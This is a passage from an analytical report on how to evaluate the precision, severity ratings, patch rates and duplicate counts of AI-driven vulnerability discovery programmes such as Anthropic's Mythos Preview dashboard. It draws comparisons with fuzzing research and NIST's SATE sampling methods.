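A CVE looks like the firmest confirmation because it comes from an outside authority and anyone can look it up. Fuzzing researchers have used CVEs for years to show that their tools find flaws in real software. Schloegel and colleagues read 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and found that 59 claimed CVEs, 662 in total. They picked 35 of those papers at random and traced all 339 CVEs they claimed.

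Only 145 of these (43%) were valid and either fixed or acknowledged by the developers. Another 37 (11%) were invalid because the assigning authority had rejected them, somebody had formally disputed them or the maintainer did not consider the report a bug. Maintainers had ignored 69 (20%). The other 88 (26%) were still "reserved", which means that an authority had issued the number but nobody had published the details. All 88 dated from before 2023. Researchers usually have to ask the authority to publish such records, and apparently these researchers had not.

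The person who finds a flaw can request a CVE without the maintainer's agreement. Researchers have a motive to collect as many CVEs as possible, because conferences implicitly expect a new fuzzer to have a real-world effect and a list of CVEs looks like proof of one. Of the ignored CVEs, 14 were for projects that their developers had abandoned years before or that hardly anyone used. Many of the others were for crashes in mjs, a JavaScript engine whose bug tracker was full of similar reports from fuzzers, or in yasm, an assembler whose maintainer had moved on to other work. Some CVEs for MemLock's findings came from bug reports that no maintainer had answered.

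The weak CVEs were concentrated in the papers that claimed the most CVEs. For 18 of the 35 papers, maintainers had fixed every flaw with a CVE, but those papers claimed only 67 CVEs, fewer than four each on average. The other 17 papers claimed 272, an average of 16 each, and maintainers had fixed only 76 of those, about 28%. One would expect this if some authors were pursuing high CVE counts for their own sake.

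Schloegel and colleagues argue that such CVEs, which one maintainer called "fuzzer fake CVEs", alarm people needlessly and make maintainers less willing to accept reports from fuzzers. These CVEs also raise the count that the next paper has to match.

AI companies have a similar motive to produce large numbers, but Anthropic lets the maintainer decide whether to publish an advisory. A CVE from its programme is therefore better evidence of a real vulnerability than one that a fuzzing researcher requested.

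An advisory can also remain public after the report behind it is withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew a report about the storage system MinIO on 19 August 2026, but the public advisory still stands. The page for that finding, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), gives no reason for the withdrawal. Anthropic withdraws reports for several reasons, including that somebody already knew of the flaw, so the withdrawal doesn't imply that the flaw was imaginary.

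### Severity

An agent can correctly identify a vulnerability but misjudge its severity. Developers commonly rate severity as low, medium, high or critical, often based on a score out of 10 under a scheme called CVSS. The score depends on how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and what damage the attack causes.

For 27 Mythos Preview findings with CVEs, the security company Echo compared the model's ratings with later ones from maintainers and independent scorers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results.

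| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's rating | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Later rating | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Only one of the eight critical ratings was upheld. The model's rating was too high for 13 of the 27 findings and too low for one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. According to Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*, Echo's report argues that the hard part is now deciding which findings matter. Echo sells software security, so the ratings result suits its business.

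Anthropic's own comparison is much larger and more favourable. Across 1,868 findings, its models and the outside firms gave the same severity rating 88% of the time. Agreement was this common mainly because the models rated 1,128 of the findings as high and the firms nearly always agreed. The firms agreed less often with critical ratings, keeping 170 of 302 (56%) and lowering most of the rest to high.

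If Echo's eight critical findings had been a random sample of findings like these, the chance of one or none surviving would have been less than 2%. The more likely explanation is that the two comparisons used different judges. Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply their own rules, which its models have no access to when assigning a rating. The firms take some of this context into account, but a maintainer knows more about how people use the software.

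The effect on a headline count depends on which severity ratings it includes. In Anthropic's comparison, the models rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms also rated 96% of these high or critical. Confusion between the two ratings therefore has fairly little effect on a combined total, like the one in Anthropic's update of May 2026, at least if one accepts the firms' ratings. In Echo's sample, however, the number rated high or critical fell from 23 to 17.

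Older models had the same bias. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, to assess 384 known vulnerabilities. All four tended to overstate the risk.

The flaw in Temporal is one of those whose critical rating was not upheld. Temporal divides its users into separate areas called namespaces. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), one function checked a namespace's identifier but not the name that came with the request. Temporal then used that name to carry out commands with an administrator's rights, so a user of one namespace could delete another user's work. Mythos Preview found the flaw by reading the code, and the entry includes neither a reproduction nor a rating from an outside firm.

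Temporal's developers scored the flaw's severity at 2.3 out of 10, which is low. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an attacker needs write permission in some namespace on the same group of servers as the victim, and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's processes. The server's internal components must also have authority over other people's namespaces, which depends on how the owner has set up the server. None of this contradicts the model's reading of the code. By November Anthropic's dashboard listed the flaw as low severity.

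The score of 2.3 is debatable. The flaw also affected Temporal Cloud, the company's hosted service, when attacker and victim were on the same part of it. The company rated the flaw in its own product, and NIST has not added a separate score.

The model rated the MinIO flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high and MinIO settled on medium. MinIO stores files across a group of servers. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026), one internal request accepted file paths containing `../`, which means "go up one folder", so a caller could read files outside the storage area. To make the request, the caller needs a token signed with the group's root password. Anybody with that password already controls the stored data, so the flaw adds less harm than it first appears to.

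What an attacker can read depends on how MinIO is installed. A MinIO server that runs alone is not vulnerable. If MinIO runs under its own user account, the attacker can read only that account's files, though these may include encryption keys. If it runs in a container with full administrator rights, as the official image did by default for years, the attacker can read any file on the host machine.

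Help Net Security attributes such errors to facts that are hard to determine from source code. This explanation is a little too generous to the model, since the signed-token requirement is in the code. But the code doesn't show who holds the root password at a particular company or which account the server runs under there. Whoever rates the flaw has to make assumptions about typical installations, and the maintainer usually has the best information for that.

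### When maintainers do nothing

Maintainers make mistakes too, and they may leave a real bug unfixed because they have no time. Google's developers rejected correct warnings about the formatting function week after week. Ayewah and colleagues found that the bugs Google had fixed were five months old on average, while those still open were nine months old. They attributed the difference partly to original programmers moving to other projects and partly to developers trusting code that had run for a long time without trouble, and neither reason depends on whether the warning was correct.

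AI agents have made the shortage of time worse. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Outside help with ratings is also becoming scarcer. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post by a critic of the company, notes that in April 2026 NIST restricted its analysis to a few priority groups of CVEs. These include flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in software the US government relies on.

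How much a maintainer's silence counts against a finding depends on how often the project answers reports. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being real, and the project leaves 80% of real reports and 95% of false ones unanswered for three months. Three months of silence then lowers the chance that the finding is real only to 46%. If the project instead leaves only 10% of real reports unanswered, the same silence lowers the chance to less than 10%. Silence from curl would therefore be much stronger evidence that a finding is false than silence from yasm.

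A reasoned rejection differs from no reply, so a useful count would list accepted, rejected and unanswered reports separately. Of the CVEs from the fuzzing papers, 43% were valid if every ignored or reserved CVE counts as a failure. Of the 182 that had received a verdict, 145 (80%) were valid. The 80% figure is probably too high, because maintainers are more likely to answer reports about clear and serious flaws.

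## What a reviewed sample says about findings nobody has reviewed

Anthropic's 94.2% also comes from findings that may not be typical. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings, or 17% of the total. The 94.2% figure holds for the other 31,590 only if they resemble the ones Anthropic sent for review.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's dashboard begins with candidates, which are unchecked findings. An outside firm reviews some of them before they go to a maintainer. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainer, in some cases because the maintainer asked for them.

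| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Reported to maintainers, total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers have received 31% of the 6,009 findings that firms judged valid. The other 4,147 include confirmed bugs that Anthropic has not had the capacity to report, and probably some that somebody else had already reported. Dividing the 5,087 findings that maintainers have received by 6,009 would overstate the share at 85%, because most of the 5,087 never went through a firm, and Anthropic warns that those may include false positives.

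### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

The dashboard's true positives are the findings that a firm judged to be real bugs. They include bugs that somebody had already reported, as well as "won't fix" bugs, which the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code.

Anthropic's reason is that the firms judge each report before the maintainer has seen it, so they can't know what the maintainer will do. That is a fair reason to count this way at first, and the resulting rate is a reasonable measure of how often the model describes a real defect. But maintainers have now responded to thousands of reports, so Anthropic could publish a second rate based on their verdicts. The dashboard also omits the number of known or "won't fix" bugs, so outsiders can't subtract them.

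VulnCheck found it odd that the rate had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic was withdrawing reports and marking others as duplicates. The definition explains this, because a duplicate of a real bug still counts as a true positive. A withdrawn entry isn't necessarily false either, since Anthropic withdraws an entry when an edit to its details requires a new one. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries had been false findings that a firm had wrongly passed, the rate would still be 87.7%.

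Other definitions give very different shares, partly because some of the numbers take much longer to arrive than others.

| Share | Value | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Judged valid, of those reviewed | 94.2% | Little, since the verdict comes with the review |
| Reported after review, of those reviewed | 29% | Lowers it, since confirmed bugs are waiting to go out |
| Acknowledged, of those reported | 71% | Lowers it, since some maintainers have yet to reply |
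| Patched, of those reported | 12% | Lowers it, since many repairs are unfinished |
| Patched, of all candidates | 1.7% | Lowers it most, since few candidates have reached a maintainer |

One way to allow for delay is to look only at old reports. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, noted in June that 1,596 findings had reached maintainers. If all 629 patches were for findings in that group, maintainers would have fixed 39% of it in more than five months. The real share must be lower, unless many of the 1,596 were duplicates. In May Anthropic had attributed the small number of patches partly to the programme's youth, since most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. That no longer explains why old reports remain unpatched. Anthropic also said that maintainers are overloaded and that some fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the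 repair. Those explanations could still apply.

Delay can also make a figure look too good. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it would leave out slower repairs that were still unfinished.

### From 1,752 reviewed findings to "nearly 3,900"

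In the same update, Anthropic used the reviewed findings to estimate how many serious vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found in open-source code. The model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. Applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 gives 3,873, which Anthropic described as "nearly 3,900".

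Of the estimated 3,873 serious vulnerabilities, reviewers had confirmed 1,094, all among the 1,752 findings they had assessed. The other 2,779 are an estimate for the 4,450 findings they had not assessed, calculated by assuming that serious vulnerabilities are equally common in both groups. If they are half as common in the unassessed group, the total is about 2,500. With no assumption about how common they are, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

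Help Net Security reports an objection from Echo, the security company that compared the model's severity ratings with later ones. Echo argued that the 1,900 findings firms had reviewed by May were probably not a random sample, so the 90.8% rate at which they held up might apply only to the best candidates.

Anthropic's own numbers show that Echo was right about the draw. The model had rated about 92% of the reviewed findings high or critical, but only 27% of all candidates had those ratings. A random draw of 1,900 would not produce that share. Anthropic says it gives priority to the most severe findings, so the firms had reviewed only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates with lower ratings.

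The objection weakens the 3,900 estimate less than it weakens the 90.8% figure. Anthropic applied the 62.4% only to findings that the model had also rated high or critical, so a preference for severe findings doesn't by itself bias the estimate. The estimate could still be biased if, for example, reviewers started with the critical findings, with those that came with a working demonstration, or with projects whose maintainers answer quickly. Anthropic has not explained how it chose among the 6,202 findings.

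The later reviews are some evidence against Echo's suspicion. If Anthropic had sent the best candidates first, the share judged valid should have fallen over time, but it rose. Between 22 May and 2 November, the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and judged 95.7% of them valid. There is similar evidence from curl, whose maintainers found a real defect in 41 of 45 reports they received directly.

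This evidence isn't decisive, because Anthropic added almost 15,000 candidates over the same months, some of them probably from better models, and the firms may have been reviewing the best of the new ones. The number of candidates that no firm had reviewed grew from about 21,000 to 31,590.

### Why the first findings checked look better

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 findings. For 200 of them it supplies a file that reproduces the fault, and 190 of these are real. The other 800 findings are supported only by written arguments, and half are real. Reviewers start with the findings that have files because those are quick to confirm. After 200 reviews, all of them correct, they measure a precision of 95%, although only 590 of the 1,000 findings (59%) are real. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 118 real findings on average.

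The same thing happens with any effective ranking, whether it uses severity, the model's confidence or the type of bug. Ranking is the right way to protect users, because reviewers see the worst flaws first. But the better the ranking, the more misleading it is to judge the remaining findings by the precision of those at the top.

Anthropic's severity figures probably contain an example. In May, counting only findings they judged real, firms had upheld 69% of the model's high or critical ratings as high or critical. In the comparison published in November, they upheld 96%. That comparison covers 1,868 findings, almost exactly the number that Anthropic had reported to maintainers after review, which suggests that it includes only reported findings. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so a finding that a firm had downgraded to medium was less likely to be included. The model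 may also have become better at rating severity.

Firms judged 6,009 of the 37,966 candidates valid and 367 invalid, leaving the rest unreviewed. From the dashboard alone, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 15.8%, if all the others are false, to 99.0%, if all the others are real.

| Share of unreviewed findings that are real | Share of all candidates that are real |
|---|---|
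| 0% | 15.8% |
| 25% | 36.6% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 75% | 78.2% |
| 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 99.0% |

Neither extreme is plausible. It would be very strange if Anthropic had picked out every real bug for review. But a precision of 60% or 70% for the whole set would fit everything on the dashboard, and would mean more than 10,000 false findings instead of about 2,200.

### How NIST drew its samples

NIST faced the same problem when it studied static analysers. *The Second Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2009* (Okun, Delaitre and Black, 2010) describes an exercise in which the makers of eight analysers ran them on four open-source programs. The tools produced 19,287 warnings, even after NIST set aside two very common kinds from one tool. The analysts could not check them all, so they selected 521 to check, taking 30 from each of 17 tool reports and all 11 from the eighteenth.

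NIST chose the warnings partly at random. It grouped each report's warnings by type and by severity, on a scale from 1 (most severe) to 5, and then proceeded as follows:

1. Take one random warning from every group with severity 1 to 4.
2. If that gives fewer than 30, take three more from each group with severity 1, two from each with severity 2 and one from each with severity 3. Repeat as needed.
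3. If those groups run out, take warnings with severity 4, and then severity 5.

This method makes severe warnings a much larger share of the sample than they are of all warnings. Only 2% of all warnings had severity 1, while 34% had severity 5. The raw share of sampled warnings that prove real is therefore not an estimate of the tool's precision. The evaluator can convert it into one because they know how likely each warning was to be chosen.

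For example, suppose a tool gives 20 severe warnings and 200 minor ones, and analysts check ten of each at random. They find that nine of the severe ones and four of the minor ones are real, which is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Applying each group's rate to all its warnings gives an estimated 18 real severe warnings and 80 real minor ones, which is 98 out of 220, or about 45%. Anthropic could use the same correction and still give priority to severe findings if it also sent the firms a random selection of the others. The correction can't help with groups that had no chance of selection, which in NIST's procedure often included severity 5 warnings.

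NIST's analysts could give four verdicts: a true weakness, a true but insignificant one, not a weakness, or unknown. They had found the previous year that a choice between true and false was too crude. "True but insignificant" would suit most of the bugs that curl declined to treat as vulnerabilities. After presenting the results at a workshop, the analysts rechecked all 521 warnings for their own mistakes. Okun and colleagues still warned readers not to use the results to rate or choose tools.

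### How many findings to check

A random sample large enough to settle the question would be small. If reviewers check n randomly chosen findings and a share p of them is real, then the margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when half of the findings are real. With p = 0.5 and n = 400, it is 0.049, so a sample of 400 findings is enough to estimate precision to within five percentage points, whatever its true value. If the true precision is near 94%, the margin for the same sample is about 2.3 points.

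The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for 38,000 findings as for a million, provided each finding has the same chance of selection. The 6,376 reviews the firms have already done can't replace that sample, even though there are 16 times as many. A larger sample reduces the error from chance, but not the error from choosing findings in a way that favours real ones.

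From May to November the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day. At that pace they would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, but only about two weeks to review a random sample of 400. Reviewing the sample would delay some reports of serious flaws, but Anthropic would learn whether its estimate for the whole set is sound.

Outsiders would also want to know that the sample was random. Anthropic already has most of what it would need to show this. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Anyone can later check that the published details produce the same code, so Anthropic can't alter them unnoticed. If it published a hash for every candidate and then let a public lottery choose 400 of them, it could not swap an embarrassing finding for a better one.

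A sample of 400 would give only one figure for all projects together, and separate figures for each type of bug or each severity level would need more reviews. The result would also depend on how the reviewers defined a real vulnerability, so on curl even a perfect random sample could have given either 91% or 11%.

### 629 patched or 217 fixed

VulnCheck counts 217 fixed findings in the ledger, the public list where Anthropic publishes the hashes, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patched findings, and the two counts have never matched.

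| | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2026 | 97 | 27 |
| September 2026 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2026 | 629 | 217 |

Much of the gap probably comes from when the ledger reveals details. Anthropic explains that an entry first shows only the hash and a date, then adds a status and severity ratings once the maintainer has the report. The entry names the project only when the disclosure window closes, normally around 45 days after a patch. The 202 fixed findings in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, come from 113 named projects, so the ledger apparently marks a finding as fixed only when it names the project. A recently patched finding would still appear as "disclosed".

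The 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap. All 421 patches that the dashboard showed in early September were at least 55 days old by 2 November, but the ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed on that date. At least 204 patches had therefore passed the normal wait without appearing as fixed. Anthropic allows exceptions to the wait and updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, which may account for some of them. Garrity suspects that AI produced the ledger with too little human review, and VulnCheck has reported an apparent error in the ledger's count of disclosed findings.

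The figure of 629 is the better estimate of how many findings maintainers have patched, and 217 is closer to the number that outsiders can check in the ledger. VulnCheck's own research supports the higher figure. It searched CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes and found 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic, though some may come from work outside the programme. VulnCheck's statement that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's count rose by 208.

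### Two other programmes

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, check findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the findings by hand and worked out a fix for each one they confirmed. They spent about two days on each project.

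If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the raw findings became reports. That share isn't the model's precision, because the researchers may have dropped findings that were false, duplicate or trivial, or that they had no time to review. The published totals don't separate these cases.

By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The pilot's patch rate is either far above the 12% in Anthropic's programme or about the same, depending on what counts as a patch. In Anthropic's glossary, a finding is patched when a patch has "landed", so the comparable figure for the pilot seems to be 56%. But the dashboard's text refers to fixes that maintainers have created and released, and on that definition the pilot's figure is 14%. The pilot also supplied suggested repairs and worked with only six projects, so a higher rate of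 fixes would not show that its model was more accurate.

The security company Trail of Bits runs a programme called Patch the Planet with OpenAI. The company's public dashboard for the programme listed 2,036 potential bugs, of which 1,357 were "reported + confirmed", 213 had a fix awaiting the maintainer's approval and 466 had a fix the maintainer had accepted. A reader could easily take 1,357 out of 2,036, or 67%, as the precision.

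The three numbers add up to exactly 2,036, so each bug has one status, and "reported + confirmed" contains only the bugs that do not yet have a fix. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, which has slightly later figures, labels the same group "awaiting patch". This share will fall as Trail of Bits writes more patches, even if every report is correct, so it does not measure how many reports are correct.

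Adding the three groups together doesn't give the precision either, because the answer would always be 100%. Trail of Bits notes that the total includes reports closed during triage, some of which maintainers may have rejected. Rejected reports have no status of their own, so any rejections must be counted in those three groups. The strongest claim the dashboard supports is that maintainers had accepted fixes for 23% of the reports. That figure depends heavily on the help maintainers got, since Trail of Bits writes patches itself. The list also includes minor matters, such as an error in a library's documentation.

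Several maintainers praise the programme on the company's site, and one says that the findings "were all correct". Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they are not a random sample, and neither were Anthropic's first 1,900 findings. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits engineers also reviewed every security issue before submitting it, because even the best models produce many false positives. To calculate the model's precision, you would need to know how many findings the engineers reviewed and how many they rejected, and the dashboard gives neither number.

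## When two findings are the same vulnerability

An agent can report the same flaw several times, by different routes and in different words, so it may have found far fewer vulnerabilities than it reports, even if every finding is real. An evaluator has to decide when two findings are the same vulnerability before counting them.

### One fix, one vulnerability

The most useful definition is that two findings are the same vulnerability if one minimal fix removes both. A fix is minimal if it contains nothing beyond what one fault requires. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) applies this definition to crashes. If two inputs crash a program, and neither does after a developer applies such a fix, both inputs revealed the same bug.

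Suppose a function copies a name into a block of memory without checking the name's length, and ten places in the program call that function. An agent might report ten findings, each describing a different path to the same overflow. A single length check inside the function would fix all ten, so they are one vulnerability.

Deciding whether two findings are the same vulnerability is harder when the check could go in either the function or its callers. Anthropic's agent found the Ghostscript flaw because developers had fixed one caller of a function and overlooked another. Counting by the developers' repairs gives two vulnerabilities, but a single check inside the function might have fixed both, which would make the count one.

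A single commit may repair several unrelated faults. Such a commit isn't a minimal fix, so an evaluator has to split it into separate repairs before counting vulnerabilities.

A mistake that a programmer has copied into three files is three vulnerabilities, because an attacker can still use any copy that the developers don't repair. This holds even if the count seems too generous to an agent, which needs little skill to find the second copy after the first.

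Some real flaws fit the definition badly. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, describe one in Conduit, their codename for a program that passes requests to AI companies' models. A caller could make Conduit send a request carrying the company's credentials to any server the caller chose. One outdated route skipped the check on the destination, and elsewhere the check covered only one spelling of a setting. Developers could close these gaps one by one or check every destination just before the request goes out. Galea Curmi and Wilde treated the whole problem as one finding and recommended the central check, among other changes. However, they told their models to treat two findings as duplicates during review only if both concerned the same place in the same file. Under that rule, the two gaps could have counted separately.

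### Nine bugs behind 57,142 crashes

Fuzzing researchers rarely have the fixes when they count bugs, so they use shortcuts. Klees and colleagues tested the two most popular, each appearing in seven of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed.

One shortcut compares code coverage, the record of which parts of the program ran. The fuzzer AFL, short for american fuzzy lop, does this in three steps:

1. It records every jump the program makes from one block of code to another.
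2. When an input crashes the program, it compares the jumps in that run with those in all earlier crashes.
3. It calls the crash unique if the run made a jump that no earlier crash had made, or skipped one that every earlier crash had made.

Any difference in the path to the fault can therefore create another "unique" crash. If a program always crashes, but first takes one branch for inputs starting with "a" and another for all other inputs, AFL would count two crashes for its single bug.

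The other shortcut uses the call stack, the list of functions that are in progress when the program crashes, with the most recent at the top:

1. Record the call stack at the crash.
2. Keep the top few entries, usually three to five.
3. Turn them into a short code, or fingerprint, and treat all crashes with the same fingerprint as one bug.

The result depends on how many call-stack entries the evaluator keeps in the fingerprint. Suppose a function called `format` damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. With three entries, the evaluator correctly counts one bug. With five, the fingerprint also includes `f` or `g`, so the evaluator counts the same bug twice. With two, the evaluator would merge this bug with a bug in any other function that damages text before calling `prepare`.

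To measure these errors, Klees and colleagues ran AFL and a variant called AFLFast on an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes the function names in compiled C++ programs. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique. Developers had fixed most of the bugs in the years since that version, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change, and ran every input on every version, about 46 million runs. If an input stopped crashing the program at a particular version, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed there.

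They built each version with AddressSanitizer and a similar detector, and treated any error these reported as a crash, because a change can stop a crash by accident, for instance by moving data around in memory. They also read every change that had stopped a crash to see whether it fixed more than one fault. Only one did, a batch of changes imported from another copy of the code, and they split it into five fixes.

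Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. The researchers calculated that code coverage had overstated the number of bugs by a factor of 6,339. Fingerprints based on three call-stack entries were much more accurate, but still produced 595 fingerprints for nine bugs, or about 66 per bug.

The overcount varied enormously from bug to bug, as five of the nine show.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Fingerprints | Fingerprints shared with other crashes |
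|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Dividing crash counts by a standard factor would therefore not correct them. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but its lead in actual bugs was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

Grouping crashes by fingerprint can also hide bugs. About 16% of fingerprints matched crashes from more than one bug. Most bugs also had fingerprints of their own, so an evaluator who kept one crash per fingerprint would still have counted them. Bug G had none, and the evaluator would have discarded both inputs that revealed it if crashes from other bugs with the same fingerprints had come first.

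The same thing happens in firmware, the software built into devices. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes two blocks of memory close together in one device's firmware. Overflowing either one damages the same stored address, and the firmware crashes later, when it uses that address. The two overflows need separate fixes, but a method that looks only at where the crash occurred would count them as one.

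Counts of "unique" crashes can mislead in published research. On three programs, MemLock, a fuzzer that searches for inputs that exhaust memory, found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL. Schloegel and colleagues traced MemLock's crashes to the underlying bugs and showed that it had found only three, while AFL had found four. One likely reason is that MemLock steers towards deeply nested function calls, which can cause AFL's coverage rule to count the same bug more than once.

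MemLock claimed 26 CVEs. Six of these, CVE-2020-36370 to CVE-2020-36375, refer to the same bug in the JavaScript engine mjs, and the engine's maintainers never acknowledged that bug. Counting it once leaves at most 21 distinct bugs, and Schloegel and colleagues found the same pattern in other groups of MemLock's CVEs.

### Findings written in prose

An agent's finding may have no crash to fingerprint, and two reports of the same flaw, such as Rocket.Chat's broken password check, could name different files and describe different weaknesses. But a written finding usually explains the cause, which a call stack does not, so an evaluator can ask a language model whether one fix would remove the flaws described in both reports.

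Models can also help when there is a crash. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn call stacks and AddressSanitizer messages into lists of numbers, then grouped crashes whose numbers were close. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 known bugs, this method produced 75 groups, while a tool that used call-stack fingerprints produced 1,213. But a total close to the number of bugs doesn't mean the crashes were grouped correctly. For the image tool tiffcp, the method produced six groups for six bugs, yet about 15% of the crashes were in a group that belonged mainly to another bug.

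*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) and *PatchIsland* describe systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Duplicate submissions lowered a team's score, so teams had reason to remove them. The system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* first merged crashes that occurred at the same line. It then gave the remaining crash reports to three language models and merged any pair that at least two of them classified as duplicates.

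The first step can go wrong when the recorded line is in the detector's own code. Anthropic lists a finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP under the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file is part of AddressSanitizer, so faults in unrelated parts of FreeRDP could produce the same title.

*PatchIsland* (2026) comes closer to defining a vulnerability by its fix. The system writes a patch for one crash and then checks whether the patch also stops others. In the contest, 42 patches identified 65 of 105 crashing inputs as duplicates. The method can't group inputs until it has a working patch, so 17 inputs from two vulnerabilities that it failed to repair stayed separate. A patch can also be so broad that it groups different vulnerabilities together. One patch fixed three, and a patch that rejected all input would make every bug in the program count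 as one.

A model can identify duplicate reports from explanations of the flaws, without a patch. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had agents search core parts of Windows for flaws. Their judging model reads the agent's explanation of each flaw together with records of attempts to repeat the crash on four fresh machines. It merges two reports only if the evidence shows that one minimal fix would block both. It correctly grouped all 48 reports of ten known bugs, while grouping by call stack split the same bugs into 20 groups. But the test was small enough that a judge that misplaced 6% of reports at random would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

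In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a method matched duplicate findings, which included ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. They took 307 findings from three code repositories and asked a model whether fixing the cause of one would also fix another. Experts had confirmed 67 matching pairs. Over five runs, 98.8% of the method's matches were correct on average, and it found 97.6% of the confirmed pairs.

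Even with error rates this low, false matches may become common as the number of findings grows. No run made more than one false match among 17,177 pairs, but a project with 1,000 findings has 499,500 pairs, so the same rate would give about 29. Errors can also chain together, so a model that wrongly matches A with B and B with C counts three vulnerabilities as one. A missed match adds one to the count, while a false match can remove a real vulnerability, which nobody then fixes.

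Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching reports to flaws the hardest part of scaling up their study, in which 24 combinations of model and harness each searched Conduit twice. Some reports described one cause in different words or at different locations, and others combined several causes. The researchers had to split the combined reports into single claims, then match each claim to a known flaw or list it as new. When they later reviewed reports that the models had discarded, 84 groups at first appeared to be new, confirmed flaws, but only 27 remained after a full check for duplicates.

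Their results also show how much adding up separate searches can inflate a total. With repeats removed within each run, the counts from the 48 runs add up to 3,352 security flaws. Matching findings across runs reduces that to 265. The total of more than ten thousand that Anthropic and its partners reported in May 2026 would also be inflated if several partners searched the same libraries and nobody matched their findings.

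### Duplicates on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic says that since its first round of findings, it has used Claude to remove duplicate crashes before people check the rest. Many duplicates still reached its ledger, where the number of entries marked "duplicate" rose from 2 to about 1,670 between early September and 2 November 2026.

VulnCheck sees this as confirming a warning Garrity gave in September. He argued that the longer Anthropic holds on to findings, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaws first.

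The dashboard's glossary contradicts that reading. Anthropic (2026) uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that was "the same bug as another of our findings". Three totals also fell between October and November: findings reported to maintainers, findings reported without an outside firm's review, and findings that maintainers had acknowledged. Anthropic attributes the drop to removing many such duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The total for findings reported after a firm's review did not fall, so most of the duplicates probably went to maintainers without that review.

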